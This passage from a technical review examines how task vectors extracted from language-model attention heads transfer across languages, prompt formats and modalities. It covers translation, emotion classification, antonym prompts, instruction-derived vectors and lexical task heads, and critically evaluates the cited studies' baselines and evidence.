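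The correct translations fell in rank for all three vectors and in several answer languages, with the largest drop in the same middle layers where injection had helped most. So the direction from French prompts contains something the model also uses for other languages. Both explanations predict this drop, since the correct translation would fall whether the model lost the task or only its bias toward related foreign words.

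The researchers then checked whether the removal had damaged the models more generally. They ran 11 standard tests on each of the three models, which gave 33 pairs of scores. Of these, 21 did not change, nine changed by one percentage point and two changed by two points. The remaining score, Gemma's on a set of yes-or-no questions called BoolQ, fell from 73 to 70 per cent, slightly more than the range of one to two points that Laiyk and colleagues state.

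Three of the tests were German, Spanish and French versions of MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Scores on these changed by at most two points, so the models don't seem to need the direction to understand foreign text. The tests are weaker evidence about producing foreign text, because they are all multiple choice, and a model that had become worse at finding foreign words could still choose the right answers.

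The drop in translation performance after removing the translation vector's direction also can't show that the direction is used only for translation. In Gemma, the function vectors for antonyms and translation come from many of the same attention heads, so removing the antonym vector's direction might make translation worse too. If it did, the original drop would be weaker evidence of a component specific to translation.

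### Instruction-tuned models

Laiyk and colleagues also extracted vectors from the base version of each model and injected them into the version trained further to follow instructions. The ranks of correct translations still improved across the ten languages, though usually by less than in the base model.

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B further on examples of translation, the attention heads important for translating from English to Chinese hardly changed. When they instead continued its general training on a billion tokens of web text, the set of important heads changed considerably. A vector may therefore remain more effective after fine-tuning on a task than after more general training.

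### From words to sentences

Tests on whole sentences distinguish the two explanations better than tests on single words. A preference for foreign words related to the source might produce relevant vocabulary, but it would not by itself produce a sentence with the same meaning as the original.

Laiyk and colleagues took 150 English sentences from FLORES-200, a set of sentences with professional translations into many languages. They added the vector at every input position and at each new token the model generated. GPT-4o identified the language of each output, which was not fixed in advance, and the researchers compared the output with the reference translation in that language.

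Most outputs scored high on XCOMET, a trained model that estimates how well a translation preserves the meaning, although the vectors produced more poor translations than a plain instruction to translate did. Scores on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with the reference, were mostly low for both methods.

The high XCOMET scores are the study's best evidence that the vector can make the model translate. The BLEU scores are low partly because a sentence has many acceptable translations. The low scores also make it unlikely that the model often repeated the English sentence, since a copy would have received a perfect BLEU score if GPT-4o had labelled it as English and the researchers had compared it with the English reference.

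The sentence test doesn't show whether the vector leaves the target language unspecified, because the scores could be just as high if the French vector produced mostly French sentences and the German vector mostly German ones. Counting the output languages for each vector would show whether this happened. In sentence translation, the target language and the meaning may also come from different places in the model, because *Translation Heads* (2026) finds separate heads for each.

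### Better ranks without correct answers

All three models are small, with two to three billion parameters, and nearly all the evidence concerns single words. Measuring rank instead of accuracy is probably a more serious limitation, because a translation can rise thousands of places in the model's ranking without becoming its answer.

Adler and colleagues measured accuracy on one of the same models, Gemma 2 2B. They selected ten heads by their causal effect, as Todd and colleagues do, and injected the heads' average outputs into prompts without demonstrations. The model answered correctly 79 per cent of the time for antonyms and 90 per cent for capitals, but only about 3 per cent for translation. They added each head's output at its own layer, which on average worked better in their tests than Laiyk and colleagues' method of adding one summed vector. They also used fewer and different prompts,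 so the translation figure may not apply exactly to Laiyk and colleagues' experiments. But it suggests that a standard translation vector in this model could improve the ranks a great deal and still almost never produce a correct translation.

The cause seems to be both what the heads contribute and which heads the method selects. When Adler and colleagues subtracted what each head typically adds in ordinary text, accuracy on translation rose to 24 per cent. They then chose the heads whose output on translation prompts differed most from their typical output, regardless of causal effect, and accuracy reached 71 per cent. Only two of the ten heads were the same as before, and most of the new ones were in earlier layers. The heads in earlier layers also vary more from task to task. Comparing the new selection of heads between French, German and Spanish would therefore be a stricter test of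 whether the translation directions share a mechanism, because less of the overlap would come from heads that serve every task.

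## Does a classification vector made from texts in one language work in another?

The translation experiments kept the source words in English and changed the language of the answers. In August 2026, Xue and colleagues did the reverse in a study of emotions. Their models read a short text in English, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian and named the emotions its writer seemed to feel, using English words such as "anger". The researchers extracted a vector from the texts in each language and tested it on texts in all five.

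Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) describe in *BRIGHTER* how they collected the texts and had fluent speakers label them. The English and German texts come from Reddit, the Spanish ones from YouTube and the Chinese ones from Weibo. They are not translations of one another, so applying a vector to a new language usually means applying it to a new kind of text as well. The possible labels are anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, but the English set doesn't include disgust. A text can have several labels or none.

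### Macro-F1

The measure is macro-F1, which Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 11*, also used to rank the entries in a competition on the same data. For each emotion, it starts from the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of texts the model correctly labels with the emotion, $FP$ is the number it wrongly labels with that emotion, and $FN$ is the number that express the emotion but don't get the label. Suppose 40 of 100 texts express fear, and the model labels 30 as "fear", 20 of them correctly. Then $TP = 20$, $FP = 10$ and $FN = 20$, and the score is 40/70, or 57 per cent. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores across all emotions, so a rare emotion counts as much as a common one.

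When the prompt contains no demonstrations, Xue and colleagues score only the first token the model generates, so the model can name at most one emotion per text. If every text expressed two emotions and the model always named one of them correctly, it would miss half of the labels and score about 67 per cent. With demonstrations, the model may generate up to ten tokens, enough to list several emotions, so scores with and without demonstrations are not directly comparable.

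### One set of heads for five languages

Xue and colleagues used a different task, built by Todd and colleagues, to choose the attention heads. In this task, the model sees five words, four naming objects and one naming a concept, and has to pick the concept. Xue and colleagues took the top 20 heads for this task in Qwen3 8B and the top five in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used the same heads for every language. To make each emotion vector, they recorded these heads' outputs on prompts with five demonstrations in that vector's language, and repeated this with five random seeds.

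Xue and colleagues inject the vectors at all the layers that contain selected heads instead of at a single layer. When Todd and colleagues added a sentiment vector to GPT-J at one layer, it had little effect. Xue and colleagues likewise find small gains when the selected heads lie in only one or two layers, and larger gains when they are spread over more. But sets of heads that cover more layers usually also contain more heads, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of layers from that of the number of heads. In Qwen, the gains level off after about six heads.

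The best number of heads differs between the two models but hardly changes from language to language, so one ranking of heads works for all five.

### Results without demonstrations

The study uses two kinds of prompt without demonstrations. The clean prompt tells the model to classify emotions and lists the possible answers. The other prompt drops the instruction and adds two distracting lists, one of colours and one of nations. Each cell in this table gives Qwen's score with the clean prompt, followed by its score with the distracting one:

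| Vector from | English texts | German texts | Chinese texts | Spanish texts | Russian texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vector | 36.4 / 0.6 | 16.9 / 0.5 | 18.4 / 0.0 | 41.4 / 8.0 | 52.5 / 1.8 |
| English | 53.7 / 48.6 | 44.1 / 38.2 | 44.2 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 51.8 | 72.1 / 58.9 |
| German | 50.5 / 45.4 | 41.9 / 35.6 | 43.3 / 40.7 | 60.3 / 49.4 | 70.7 / 57.8 |
| Chinese | 51.5 / 46.3 | 41.3 / 36.2 | 43.5 / 42.2 | 60.5 / 51.0 | 71.2 / 58.8 |
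| Spanish | 54.4 / 50.2 | 42.9 / 37.8 | 43.9 / 42.2 | 62.8 / 54.0 | 72.4 / 60.3 |
| Russian | 52.1 / 49.4 | 43.0 / 39.2 | 43.6 / 42.7 | 62.3 / 53.9 | 74.5 / 64.6 |

Every vector improves every score, and the best one isn't always from the same language as the text. On German texts with the clean prompt, the score is 41.9 with the German vector and 44.1 with the English one. On English texts with the distracting prompt, the English vector raises the score from 0.6 to 48.6, and the Spanish one to 50.2.

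Averages over the five languages show how little is lost by changing language:

| Model and prompt | No vector | Vector from the same language | Vector from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clean | 33.1 | 55.3 | 54.3 |
| Qwen, distracting | 2.2 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Llama, clean | 24.1 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| Llama, distracting | 20.0 | 45.6 | 44.5 |

The loss is between 0.7 and 1.4 points. For comparison, the score of Llama 3.3 70B on English texts varied by about four points when Muhammad and colleagues tried three wordings of a prompt for *BRIGHTER*.

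In Llama, a vector's source language matters more than whether that language matches the text's. With the distracting prompt, the Russian vector works best for all five languages and the English vector works worst, even for English text (40.9, against 47.6 with the Russian vector). The reason is unclear. The Russian demonstrations may make the task easier to infer, or the Russian vector may be longer and so have a stronger effect.

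The ranking of the source languages may not be stable, though. When Xue and colleagues made Qwen's vectors from prompts with five to nine demonstrations instead of five, German went from the weakest source on average to the strongest. The scores changed little, and a vector from another language still did almost as well as one from the same language (54.8 against 55.3). The evidence that vectors transfer is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which source language works best.

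### The answers are always in English

Every prompt printed in the paper has English instructions and English labels, even when the text is German. The paper shows no prompts for Chinese, Spanish or Russian texts, but it describes its English template as the one for multilingual classification. The demonstrations in the five languages therefore seem to differ only in their texts, and the answers all come from the same short list of English words.

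This could explain much of the transfer. Todd and colleagues found that the heads that make up function vectors attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations. Here those answers would be the same words, such as "fear" and "joy", whatever language the texts are in. The vectors could therefore be nearly interchangeable even if the model processed German and Chinese texts quite differently.

The task used to select the heads makes this more likely, because it involves picking a word of a certain kind from a list, and the emotion prompts also contain a list to pick from. In one of the paper's examples, the text describes someone whose heart drops. With the distracting prompt and no vector, the model answers "yellow", the first colour on the list. With a vector from another language, it correctly answers "fear". A vector that encoded only "choose from the emotions" could have caused this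 change.

Could such a vector also produce the high scores? Suppose that the model named emotions without regard to the text. If a share $p$ of the texts express an emotion and the model names it for a share $q$, the F1 score for that emotion is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p + q}$$

With five emotions and one answer per text, a model that ignores the text and names each emotion equally often has $q = 0.2$. It scores 22 per cent if a quarter of the texts express each emotion, and at most 33 per cent, when every text expresses all five. With six emotions the limit is 29 per cent. All of Qwen's scores with a vector are higher than these limits, so after the injection the model matches emotions to texts.

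But Qwen may already have been able to do that. With five German demonstrations, it scores 64.1 on German texts, so it can recognize the emotions in them. Its score of 16.9 with the clean prompt is probably due more to how it begins its answers, since only the first token is scored and an opening like "The writer feels" counts as wrong. On Chinese texts, it scores 18.4, below the 27.8 that Muhammad and colleagues report for a majority-class baseline, which ignores the text. Llama's results also fit this explanation. On Russian texts, it scores 21.9 with the clean prompt and 35.5 with the distracting one, although the distracting prompt doesn't explain the task.

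Xue and colleagues interpret the gains with the clean prompt differently. They conclude that the vectors add task information beyond the instruction, because that prompt already states the task. Comparing the probabilities of the emotion words alone, before any injection, could help decide between the explanations. If the most probable emotion word is right about as often as the model's answer after the injection, the vector supplies the set of possible answers and the model chooses among them without its help.

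Translating the labels would test more directly whether the vectors are shared across languages. The German demonstrations could end in "Wut" (anger) and "Angst" (fear), and the Chinese ones in Chinese words. This would probably lower the scores somewhat, because *BRIGHTER* found that models tend to do better when the prompt is in English. But if a German vector still made the model choose the right English label for an English text, shared answer words could not explain the result.

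A smaller problem is that the printed German prompts also offer only the five English labels, leaving out disgust, the sixth label that German texts can have. If the tests used these prompts, the German scores understate what the vectors can do.

### Similar directions

The emotion vectors from different languages have cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama. Xue and colleagues say this supports a shared representation of the task and may explain why the vectors transfer.

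The similarities don't establish this without a baseline from a different task, which neither the main text nor the appendices include. Part of the similarity may come from the English instructions and answers that all the prompts share. Comparing two vectors made from different demonstrations in the same language would also help. If English vectors from two random seeds are only 0.95 similar, changing the language makes almost no difference in Qwen.

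The two models differ as one would expect if direction matters. Llama's vectors are less similar to one another, and with the distracting prompt its scores depend more on the source language. On German texts, scores range from 30.4 to 38.6 in Llama but only from 35.6 to 39.2 in Qwen. This is only weak evidence, because there are just two models and the number of heads differs between them.

### Adding a vector to demonstrations

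Xue and colleagues also injected vectors into prompts that already contained five demonstrations. Their best result on Russian texts, 78.4, comes from a Spanish vector. They point out that this is higher than the 73.9 Qwen reaches with Russian demonstrations and no vector.

Whether that is the right comparison depends on the language of the demonstrations in the prompt. One of the paper's captions describes them both as being in the vector's language and as being in the test text's language. The scores suggest they were in the vector's language. With a Chinese vector, the score on German texts is 44.3. Without a vector, Chinese demonstrations give 45.3 on these texts, and German ones give 64.1. It is much more likely that the vector made almost no difference to a prompt with Chinese demonstrations than that it lowered the score by about 20 points for a prompt with German ones.

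The right baseline is then the score with the same foreign demonstrations and no vector. In this table, each cell gives that score first and the score with the vector second:

| Demonstrations and vector | English texts | German texts | Chinese texts | Spanish texts | Russian texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.6 → 67.6 | 45.2 → 59.1 | 49.0 → 50.3 | 68.8 → 72.2 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| German | 61.6 → 60.2 | 64.1 → 64.6 | 53.7 → 55.3 | 70.5 → 71.4 | 74.0 → 75.0 |
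| Chinese | 52.9 → 57.3 | 45.3 → 44.3 | 54.1 → 53.5 | 54.0 → 62.5 | 67.7 → 73.7 |
| Spanish | 59.2 → 59.8 | 53.3 → 55.7 | 50.4 → 54.7 | 71.6 → 76.0 | 77.4 → 78.4 |
| Russian | 51.8 → 52.6 | 44.9 → 43.2 | 53.0 → 55.9 | 55.9 → 63.4 | 73.9 → 76.2 |

Spanish demonstrations alone give 77.4 on Russian texts and the vector adds one point, so most of the advantage over Russian demonstrations comes from using Spanish ones. Across all 25 cases in the table, the vector raises the score in 21 and lowers it slightly in four, for an average gain of 2.6 points. The gain from English to German, 13.9 points, is much larger than any other, and nothing in the paper explains it.

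If the demonstrations were in the language of the test text, the evidence for transfer would be much weaker. The scores without a vector would then be those on the table's diagonal, and 14 of the 20 vectors from other languages would lower them.

A vector could raise these scores just by changing how readily the model gives each label, without improving its recognition of emotions. Xue and colleagues counted the errors for each emotion across all five languages combined. With vectors, the model finds more of the joyful texts but also mislabels more of the other texts as joyful. It gives the labels fear, sadness and surprise less readily, and gives fewer of them wrongly. Anger and disgust are the only emotions for which it both misses fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms, which is clearer evidence of better recognition.

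Without vectors, Qwen scores 66.1 on average with demonstrations in the language of the text and 57.7 with demonstrations in another language, a loss of 8.4 points. The corresponding loss for vectors with the clean prompt is only one point. A vector therefore seems to leave out much of what is specific to the language of its demonstrations.

However, demonstrations in the language of the text also come from the same collection as the text. They can show how its annotators used the labels, for instance whether they often gave two. A model limited to a one-token answer can't use this information, so the scoring may account for part of the difference.

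### Emotion labelling transfers by other means too

Conventional training also carries emotion labelling from one language to another with little loss. In one part of the competition run by Muhammad and colleagues, teams could train on labelled texts in any language except the one they were tested on. These are the best scores there, next to the best from teams that could train on the target language:

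| Training data | English | German | Chinese | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the target language | 82.3 | 74.0 | 70.9 | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Other languages only | 79.7 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 83.1 | 90.6 |

The two rows never differ by more than 2.6 points. The competition's systems scored higher, as expected, because they had a lot of training and some combined several models. But the small differences suggest that this task transfers easily between these five languages, whatever the method. Xue and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to tasks that require longer answers, such as translation.

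The study also leaves open whether a vector would help languages with little labelled text, which is the intended use, because all five of its languages have plenty. In the competition, training on other languages worked much less well for some African languages, with best scores of 39.7 for isiZulu and 21.0 for Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique. A vector can only steer a model towards a task the model is able to do, so it might help little where the model barely understands the text.

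## Are the vectors that drive a task independent of the prompt's language?

The translation experiments kept the questions in English, and the emotion experiments seem to have kept the answers in English. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, the 2026 paper with the "salty" example, Opiełka and colleagues changed the language of both. Their French antonym prompts pair words such as "heureux" (happy) and "triste" (sad), so the demonstrations contain no English.

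Researchers found that the heads that drive a task are much the same in English and French. They also found a second set of heads that represents the relation more consistently across languages but does little to trigger the task.

### Seven relations in three formats

The seven relations are antonyms, synonyms, a word's category, cause and effect ("rain" to "wet"), translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appears in three formats: open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice prompts in English, where the model answers with the letter of one of four options. Each combination has 50 prompts, for a total of 1,050. Open-ended prompts have five demonstrations and multiple-choice prompts have three. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

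To build function vectors, Opiełka and colleagues rank heads by average indirect effect, as Todd and colleagues do, but they average over all three formats. The selection therefore already favours heads that help in both English and French over heads that help only in English.

Concept vectors are computed from the same prompts, but the heads are ranked by the concept score described earlier, which comes from representational similarity analysis. To score well, a head must give similar outputs for the antonym pairs "happy, sad" and "heureux, triste", and less similar outputs for an antonym prompt and a plural prompt. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, regardless of how much those heads affect the model's answer.

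The two rankings have few heads in common. This table gives the number of heads that appear near the top of both, with the overlap expected by chance for the largest sets:

| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 | Top 100, by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the two sets of attention heads are largely distinct. This holds for the strongest heads, but among the top 100 the overlap is about three to seven times the chance level. Some of this overlap may occur because both kinds of head are most common in similar layers.

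The concept score is higher for heads that respond alike in English and French, so selecting heads by this score almost guarantees that concept vectors from the two languages will be similar. The experiments that inject the vectors are better evidence of what they represent.

### English and French are not the orthogonal pair

The best-known result in Opiełka and colleagues' paper is that function vectors for the same relation can be nearly orthogonal (cosine similarity close to 0) when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. This result compares prompt formats, so it doesn't show that vectors from English and French prompts differ.

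When the researchers changed the multiple-choice prompts so that the model answered with the word itself instead of a letter, the function vectors still grouped with those from the other multiple-choice prompts. The difference therefore doesn't seem to arise from the letter answers. Even the three heads in Llama 70B that were among the ten most influential in all three formats had nearly orthogonal outputs between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation.

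For English and French, the paper doesn't give a separate figure. It reports that function vectors within a format type have a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 70B, where "type" appears to mean open-ended or multiple choice. If the mean covers every pair of prompts of the same type, it also sets a limit on how different the languages can be. There are 350 open-ended prompts in English, 350 in another language and 350 multiple-choice prompts, so about 40 per cent of the pairs combine English with another language. Even if all the other pairs had a similarity of exactly 1, the average for these mixed pairs, $s$, would have to satisfy

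$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4\,s \geq 0.90 \quad\Rightarrow\quad s \geq \frac{0.90 - 0.60}{0.40} = 0.75$$

If the 0.90 is only for the multiple-choice prompts, this limit doesn't apply. The researchers' 2025 paper does suggest the languages are close, since its open-ended function vectors grouped by relation across languages.

However, a similarity of 0.75 or more would not show that the model represents antonyms in particular alike in English and French. Prompts of the same type have an average similarity of 0.90, and most pairs of them show different relations, so the vectors for antonyms and plurals must also be very similar. Much of the similarity probably comes from the prompts' shared layout.

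In the 2025 paper by Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors for the same relation had a mean similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. For concept vectors too, then, changing the language made less difference than changing the prompt format. Their mean similarity within a format type was lower, at 0.55. They are less similar when the relation differs, and they still tend slightly to group by question type.

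The number of demonstrations in the prompt also affects how concept vectors group. In the 2025 experiments, vectors from prompts with a single demonstration grouped by surface features, but with two demonstrations they began to group by relation.

### What the vector from French prompts adds

Opiełka and colleagues tested the vectors' effects with prompts that could continue in two ways. Each prompt gives three examples of a relation such as antonymy, then two translations from English into French, then an English query. Without intervention, the models tend to translate. For "salty", Llama 70B gives a probability of 49 per cent to the beginning of the French word "salé" and 2 per cent to the antonym "sweet".

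The researchers then injected antonym vectors made from prompts in each format. These are the tokens that gained most, with the gains in percentage points:

| Vector extracted from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English prompts | "sweet" 56, "fresh" 16, "bland" 6 | "sweet" 49, "fresh" 8, "bland" 3 |
| French prompts | "su" 31, "dou" 27, "frais" 5, "fade" 5 | "sweet" 54, "fresh" 9, "bland" 3 |
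| Multiple-choice prompts | an opening bracket, 53 | "sweet" 35, "fresh" 12, "bland" 4 |

The French function vector raises almost the same set of opposites as the English one, but in French. Besides the beginnings of the two words for sweet, the French words include "frais" (fresh) and "fade" (bland). The concept vector raises the English words in every case. The researchers' conference poster gives a second example, using the query "start". The function vectors lead to "end", "fin" or a bracketed letter, depending on the format they came from, while the concept vectors always lead to "end".

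Across all the relations, function vectors from French prompts substantially raised the probability of the French answer in the two large models, while concept vectors left it almost unchanged. In the two small models, even function vectors had a negligible effect. This difference may be due to the number of heads used rather than model size. Opiełka and colleagues used five heads for each of the large models, but only one for Llama 8B and three for Qwen 7B, and the extra heads may have brought in more information about the language.

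The language information in the vectors also appears to be quite unspecific. Function vectors from Spanish prompts favoured the French answers almost as much as those from French prompts did, whereas a vector that meant "answer in Spanish" should have favoured "dulce". The researchers suggest that the vectors carry a general signal for translation or for a foreign language, and that the prompt's own translations then determine that the language is French. The translation vectors of Laiyk and colleagues similarly promoted words in languages absent from their demonstrations.

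That explanation raises the question of what a French vector does in a prompt with no French in it. Part of the answer comes from the patching experiment between English and French mentioned earlier, which also covered multiple choice. The table gives the largest average gain in the right answer's probability from any single head in Llama 70B, and the number of function-vector heads among the five most effective:

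| Outputs recorded on | Patched into | Largest gain, in points | Function-vector heads in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | French prompts | 22 | 4 |
| French prompts | English prompts | 41 | 4 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | English prompts | 23 | 3 |
| Multiple-choice prompts | French prompts | 12 | 4 |
| English prompts | Multiple-choice prompts | 2 | 2 |
| French prompts | Multiple-choice prompts | 1 | 1 |

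In the second row, a head's output on French prompts makes the right answer to an English prompt, an English word, much more likely. In the "salty" prompt, by contrast, the full French function vector promoted French words. The difference may be due to the prompt, since only the "salty" prompt offers French as an alternative, or to the strength of the intervention. Patching replaces the output of one head, whereas for "salty" the researchers added the outputs of five heads multiplied by ten, which could turn a slight bias toward French into a strong one.

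The third row shows that direction alone is a poor guide to effect. Multiple-choice and open-ended function vectors are nearly orthogonal, yet an output from multiple-choice prompts still raised the right answer to English prompts by 23 points. An output from open-ended prompts hardly helped on multiple-choice prompts. This may be because open-ended prompts lead the heads to promote words, which would be little use to a model that has to choose a letter, but the experiment doesn't test this.

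None of the top five heads in any row was a concept-vector head. Patching between formats identified mostly the usual function-vector heads, though it could have favoured heads whose outputs don't depend on the format, since those outputs should work in any format.

### An English concept vector in a Spanish prompt

The "salty" example leaves some doubt about what the concept vector represents. It could still mean "give an English antonym", because the answer was English in every case. Opiełka and colleagues therefore changed the language of the prompt. The new prompts give antonyms in Spanish, such as "norte, sur" (north, south), followed by translations from Spanish into English. One of them ends with "vivo", which means alive. The model then has at least three reasonable answers:

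| Answer | What the model has done |
|---|---|
| "muerto" | Given the antonym in Spanish |
| "dead" | Given the antonym in English |
| "alive" | Translated the word |

Concept vectors extracted from English prompts steered the model towards the Spanish antonym, "muerto", when applied to mostly Spanish prompts. The vectors therefore don't seem to push the model to answer in English. The researchers think that they strengthen the task, while the prompt determines the language.

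This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a vector for a relation can work across languages, though the effects of both kinds of vector were smaller than in the original test. However, the prompt contains only two tasks, so a vector that merely discouraged translation would also make "muerto" more likely. Injecting the concept vector for plurals into the same prompts would test this. If the probability of "muerto" rose just as much, the gain would have little to do with antonyms.

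The researchers also compared the model's full distribution of next-token probabilities after adding a vector from English prompts with the distribution after adding one from French or multiple-choice prompts. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. The divergence was lower for concept vectors than for function vectors in every model, and the gap was larger for multiple-choice prompts than for French ones. This measure favors weak vectors, since two vectors with no effect would score 0, and concept vectors generally have smaller effects. For "salty", though, their effects are large and still consistent.

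### Adapting to the format or ignoring it

Opiełka and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from mathematics. Concept vectors come close to being invariant, the condition given earlier: a change $t$ that preserves the meaning of a prompt $x$ leaves its encoding $E(x)$ the same. Function vectors are closer to being equivariant, which means that a change in the prompt produces a corresponding change in the vector:

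$$E(t(x)) = t'(E(x))$$

If $t$ translates an antonym prompt into French, $t'$ turns a vector that promotes English opposites into one that promotes French opposites. An equivariant vector therefore encodes the prompt's format, here its language, as well as the task.

The paper uses terms such as "equivariance" loosely. Strict equivariance would require the same $t'$ for every relation, so that the vectors for antonyms and plurals changed in the same way when the prompts changed from English to French, and the paper doesn't test for that. Its practical point is that a function vector, written $a(f, \phi)$, depends on the format $\phi$ as well as the task $f$. The paper suggests that theories of in-context learning with a single vector for each task are incomplete.

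### Concept vectors do not start a task

If concept vectors ignore the language better than function vectors do, one might call them the model's real task vectors. The main objection is that they barely work without demonstrations. In the 2025 paper, Opiełka and colleagues gave these accuracies for prompts with only a query:

| Model | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
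| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 2% |

The comparison was uneven, because the concept vectors came from three heads and the function vectors from 20 or 100. But concept vectors also had a minimal effect on such prompts in the 2026 paper, which used equal numbers of heads for both kinds. The demonstrations in the ambiguous prompts already include antonyms, so the concept vector only has to make the model favor them, whereas on an empty prompt it would have to start the task. The researchers conclude that function vectors seem necessary to start a task, while concept vectors can strengthen one that is already present.

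They offer two explanations. Concept heads may recognise the relation and pass it to other heads that carry it out. The 2025 results give this some support, because concept vectors sometimes represented the correct relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. Alternatively, the concept heads may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need, in which case removing them should do little harm.

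*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, a later paper by the same three researchers and others, provides some evidence on this. The models had to complete abstract patterns, such as AAABAAA followed by B, made of English words, German words or symbols. To find concept heads, the researchers scored heads by how much their outputs depended on the pattern rather than on the kind of item or the answer format. In 17 models, they then switched off more and more heads in order of score and compared the loss of accuracy with that from removing random heads.

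Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing random heads, compared with up to 20.7 points for concept heads. Averaged over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, the loss from removing concept heads was greater than the loss from removing random ones in all 17 models. The models therefore do seem to use concept heads on this task, so "they do not drive behaviour" is too strong as a general claim. However, the 20.7-point difference came after removing nearly a fifth of all heads, or about 1,000 in Llama 70B, and a set that large may include many function-vector heads. The task is also very different from word-relation tasks, and the accuracy test in Llama 70B used only English items.

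### Instructions and demonstrations

A user can present the same task in another language, or describe it instead of demonstrating it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" and compared them with vectors from demonstrations. All the instructions were in English, and they covered 50 of the tasks built by Todd and colleagues.

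An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so they removed the task from the prompt by replacing the instruction with one of three kinds of text: unrelated tokens to which the model assigned about the same probability, a passage from Wikipedia, or an instruction for another task. They then looked for the heads that restored the right answer when patched in, and averaged the effects over the three kinds of text.

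The resulting instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts with only a query, in the best models from below 20 per cent to above 50. But most of the heads were different. The top 20 for instructions and the top 20 for demonstrations had seven heads in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 heads in the larger model would share about 0.4 on average, so the mechanisms overlap, but much less than those for English and French appear to.

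Some of the difference may come from the method, because the scrambled demonstrations still show a question-and-answer format and a passage from Wikipedia doesn't. The two procedures therefore identify heads that restore somewhat different information. English and French prompts, in contrast, can be scrambled in the same way.

The researchers also built vectors by choosing heads for one type of prompt and taking their outputs from the other. Heads chosen for instructions worked fairly well with outputs from demonstrations, while the reverse combination usually worked less well. The instruction heads therefore seem to play a minor part in learning from demonstrations too.

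Adding both vectors usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone, which suggests that they contain different information. In some cases, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues also note that function vectors didn't reveal a common representation, but that this doesn't prove none exists.

### Heads that name the task

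A different way of choosing heads does reveal one. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) projected each head's output directly onto the model's vocabulary and looked at the ten words it promoted most. When the prompt asked for the capital of Japan, some heads promoted "cities" or "towns" instead of "Tokyo". On antonym tasks, some promoted "opposite" or "reverse". The researchers call these lexical task heads because their outputs describe the task in words.

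A head counted as a lexical task head if at least one of its top ten words came from a prepared list for the task, on at least 10 per cent of prompts. Across 17 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an average of 73 per cent of these heads were the same for instructions and demonstrations. Some agreement is likely because the method uses the same word list for both kinds of prompt, but it doesn't require the words to come from the same heads.

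These heads can also start a task, at least partly. When the researchers patched the heads' average outputs into prompts containing only a query, and amplified them, they recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of the performance, depending on the task. Outputs from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as currencies instead of capitals, did not. Lexical task heads therefore differ from concept heads, which did almost nothing on query-only prompts. Whether the two sets overlap is an open question.

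Given English prompts, these heads produced descriptions of the task that match words in several languages. For "The antonym of push is", the top words of two heads included "opposite", the Spanish "contrario", the beginning of a Russian word for opposite and a Vietnamese word for reverse. Heads for the capital-city task promoted both the English and Chinese words for city. It would be easy to try this with French prompts. If the same heads still promoted "opposite" when the demonstrations were French, they would be good candidates for a representation that is independent of the prompt's language and can also start the task.

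Translation may be an exception. Its lexical task heads are identified by names of the answer language, such as "French" or "français", so their description of the task includes a language by definition.

### Images and text

Some models accept pictures as well as words, so the way a task is presented can change even more. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) studied six tasks, including naming a country's capital, an animal's Latin name and the flavour of a food. A demonstration could pair the word "strawberry" with "sweet", or a picture of a food with its flavour. The researchers recorded the state at a single token, as Hendel and colleagues did, and used it to overwrite the state in a prompt that contained only a picture.

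These are the average accuracies in per cent. Always giving the most common answer would score 14.

| Model | Vector from text | Vector from images | Text demonstrations in the prompt | Image demonstrations in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 32 | – | 18 | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 31 | 20 | 9 | 18 |
| Idefics2 | 51 | 31 | 18 | 43 |

In both models that allow the comparison, vectors made from text worked better on image prompts than vectors made from images did. Luo and colleagues suggest that image demonstrations give a noisier vector because the model first has to recognise what each image shows. The best source for a vector need not match the prompt it goes into, as Xue and colleagues also found for some pairs of languages.

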